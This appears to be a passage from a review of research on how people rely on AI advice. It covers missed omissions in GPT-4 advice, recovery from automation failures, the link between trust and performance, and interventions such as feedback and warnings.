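Language models make omission errors harder to detect. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day, and could ask GPT-4 for advice. The researchers had deleted one important step from each piece of advice. The most complete plan for each event would win $10, so participants had a reason to look for gaps. Those who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing steps.

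People who asked for advice were already less sure of their own planning, which might explain some of their omissions. Colombatto and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 300 people, in which they randomly assigned who received advice. Receiving advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. A user who has just copied an incomplete plan may therefore feel surer of it than someone who wrote a plan unaided, so self-confidence is a poor guide to when a plan needs checking.

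The two rates of appropriate reliance do not capture this kind of failure well. The advice never contradicted the participants, so they did not have to choose between it and their own judgment. The advice was also reasonable, though incomplete, so someone who accepted all of it had followed good advice.

Wrong advice can mislead trained professionals too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from an up-to-date language model significantly biased physicians' diagnoses.

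### Routine work and recovery from failure

Automation can carry out decisions as well as advise on them, and its user may then have to take over suddenly when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation has a higher degree if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

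For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with people's performance ranking. The correlation runs from −1, if more automation always went with worse performance, to +1, if it always went with better. It averaged 0.51 across 16 experiments while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People with more automation also tended to understand less of what was going on (−0.29).

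These averages show how consistent the direction of the differences was, but not how large they were. An experiment where more automation slowed recovery by a second counts as much as one where it slowed recovery by a minute. The evidence on recovery is also fairly weak. Onnasch and colleagues got p = 0.03 from a one-sided test, but the usual two-sided test would give 0.06.

The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. An example is hospital software that goes from marking a suspicious vessel to recommending blood thinners. A radiologist who looks at the marked vessel and decides for herself still practises the judgment she would need if the software failed.

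Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are. Suppose automation fails in 10 of 1,000 cases. Adding more automation raises the success rate in the other 990 cases from 90% to 96%, but lowers people's success rate in the ten failures from 80% to 50%. That prevents about 59 routine errors and causes three more failed recoveries. The extra automation is worthwhile unless a failed recovery is more than about 20 times as bad as a routine error, as it could easily be in a cockpit.

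Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They consider complex systems essentially unpredictable and different in kind from simple ones. If they are right, the 18 experiments support practising recovery from failures in the actual workplace, but are a poor basis for choosing a degree of automation in advance.

### When trusting people do worse

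Yu found that people who trusted an AI more tended to perform worse on the task. The average corrected correlation between trust and performance was −0.38 (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.26), so if two people were picked at random, the more trusting one would perform better only about 38% of the time. If trust led people to follow good advice and reject bad advice, the correlation would be positive.

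The figure is based on four studies from two articles, with 1,218 participants. In Buçinca and colleagues' article, people planned healthier meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more also followed more of its wrong suggestions. In Leichtmann and colleagues' article, more trusting people made more wrong classifications. Yu takes these results as a warning about excessive trust, particularly when an AI is less accurate, but cautions that the correlation may depend on the setting.

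Whether trust goes with better or worse performance almost certainly depends on how accurate the AI is. In a hypothetical case, trusting users follow the AI in every disagreement, distrustful users never do, and both are right 70% of the time on their own. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the trusting users score 80% and the distrustful ones 70%, so trust goes with better performance. If the same users have an AI that is right only half the time, the trusting ones score 50% and the distrustful ones still score 70%, so trust goes with worse performance.

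Researchers who study over-reliance often use an AI with an unusually high error rate so that they have enough wrong advice to analyse. In both the hotel-review experiment on performance pressure and the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, half the advice was wrong. A negative correlation in such experiments shows that trusting people follow bad advice, but trust would not necessarily lower performance with a product that is usually right. The narrow confidence interval offers little reassurance here, because it reflects only how closely four similar studies agree.

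### Ways to improve reliance

Attempts to improve appropriate reliance have had mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, interventions improved it in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, who may not have known enough to tell good advice from bad, however the system was designed.

One simple method is to have people decide before they see the advice. This should stop the machine's answer from influencing their first impression, and it shows them when they disagree with it. It helped the hurried luggage screeners in Rieger and Manzey's experiment. Buçinca and colleagues tested it along with two other methods, which made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. All three were meant to make people think before accepting an answer. They reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an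 explanation straight away, but participants liked them less.

People who think harder about advice may reject more good advice as well as more bad, so reducing over-reliance does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a prompt to think harder made the user in the first example, who got 83.4 scans right, ten percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and also ten points less likely to follow right advice. The total would fall to 82.4, because the advice is right more often than it is wrong. Experiments on such prompts therefore have to report how often people follow each kind of advice.

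In most experiments, participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, because researchers need that first answer to measure reliance. Participants may therefore rely on AI more carefully than people do at work, where the advice often appears before anyone has formed an opinion. The lung-clot software, for example, could mark a scan before the radiologist opens it.

*Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, reports that in older flight-simulator tests, pilots were less prone to the bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. People also did better when researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Working in a crew of two did not help. A second radiologist who sees the same alert may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who reads the scan without it.

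Practice with feedback might help people learn when a system is reliable. Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 articles in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers had been correct. Only ten articles included such feedback. The table shows how the combination did against the better of the two alone. (The intervals come from a Bayesian analysis, but readers can treat them much like confidence intervals.)

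| Experimental conditions | Effects | Average, g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The difference is largest where people also saw explanations (0.60, interval 0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn which ones to believe. For example, a user might learn that the heat map is usually wrong when it marks the edge of a scan.

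None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the results may reflect other differences between studies. Few effects combine explanations and feedback, and their average could be zero. Berger and colleagues had records of individual decisions for three studies, and found that people moved towards an AI that outperformed them only when they had useful signals to learn from. That kind of learning can bring a user up to the AI's level, but to exceed it, the user has to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

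At work, feedback often comes too late to learn from. A hospital could instead let radiologists practise on old scans with known diagnoses, including some that the software misread.

People may also need help noticing that a system has become worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people relied on an AI almost as much after it made errors as before, even though they said they trusted it less. This was the only one of the six studies in the review that deliberately introduced errors, so it is unclear how common this response is.

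*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* tested warnings for this situation. In a simulation, 116 people used a drone to look for potholes. At each of up to 30 points, they chose whether to inspect pictures of the road themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. People were expected to be right more than 75% of the time on their own, so they should have taken over in bad weather.

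People inspecting a road for potholes could do the inspections themselves or leave them to a drone. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability, but people who had only this indicator kept using the drone in bad weather. Other groups also received a warning when they used the drone for an inspection they would have done better themselves, if they had made the same mistake at either of the previous two points. The warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone's expression or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." Warnings led people to inspect more of the road themselves, and one of the warned groups became significantly better at detecting potholes than the group that received no warnings.

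The program could give these warnings only because the experimenters had set the drone's reliability and could estimate the participants' accuracy. Real software often does not detect its own failures. If it did, it could hand the inspection over to the user instead of giving a warning. Warnings based on a poor estimate would sometimes be wrong, and people might learn to ignore them as they do other false alarms. The experiment did not test whether a similar message could persuade people to use a good system they were neglecting.

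Another approach is to give the person and the machine different parts of the job, so that users have fewer disagreements to settle. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The average gain over the better of the person or machine alone was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 data, combinations that divided the work did significantly better than those that did not, although Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such differences without correcting for the number of tests. A hospital could try this by having the software measure clots that radiologists have already found, if it first confirmed that the software measures them more accurately than radiologists do.
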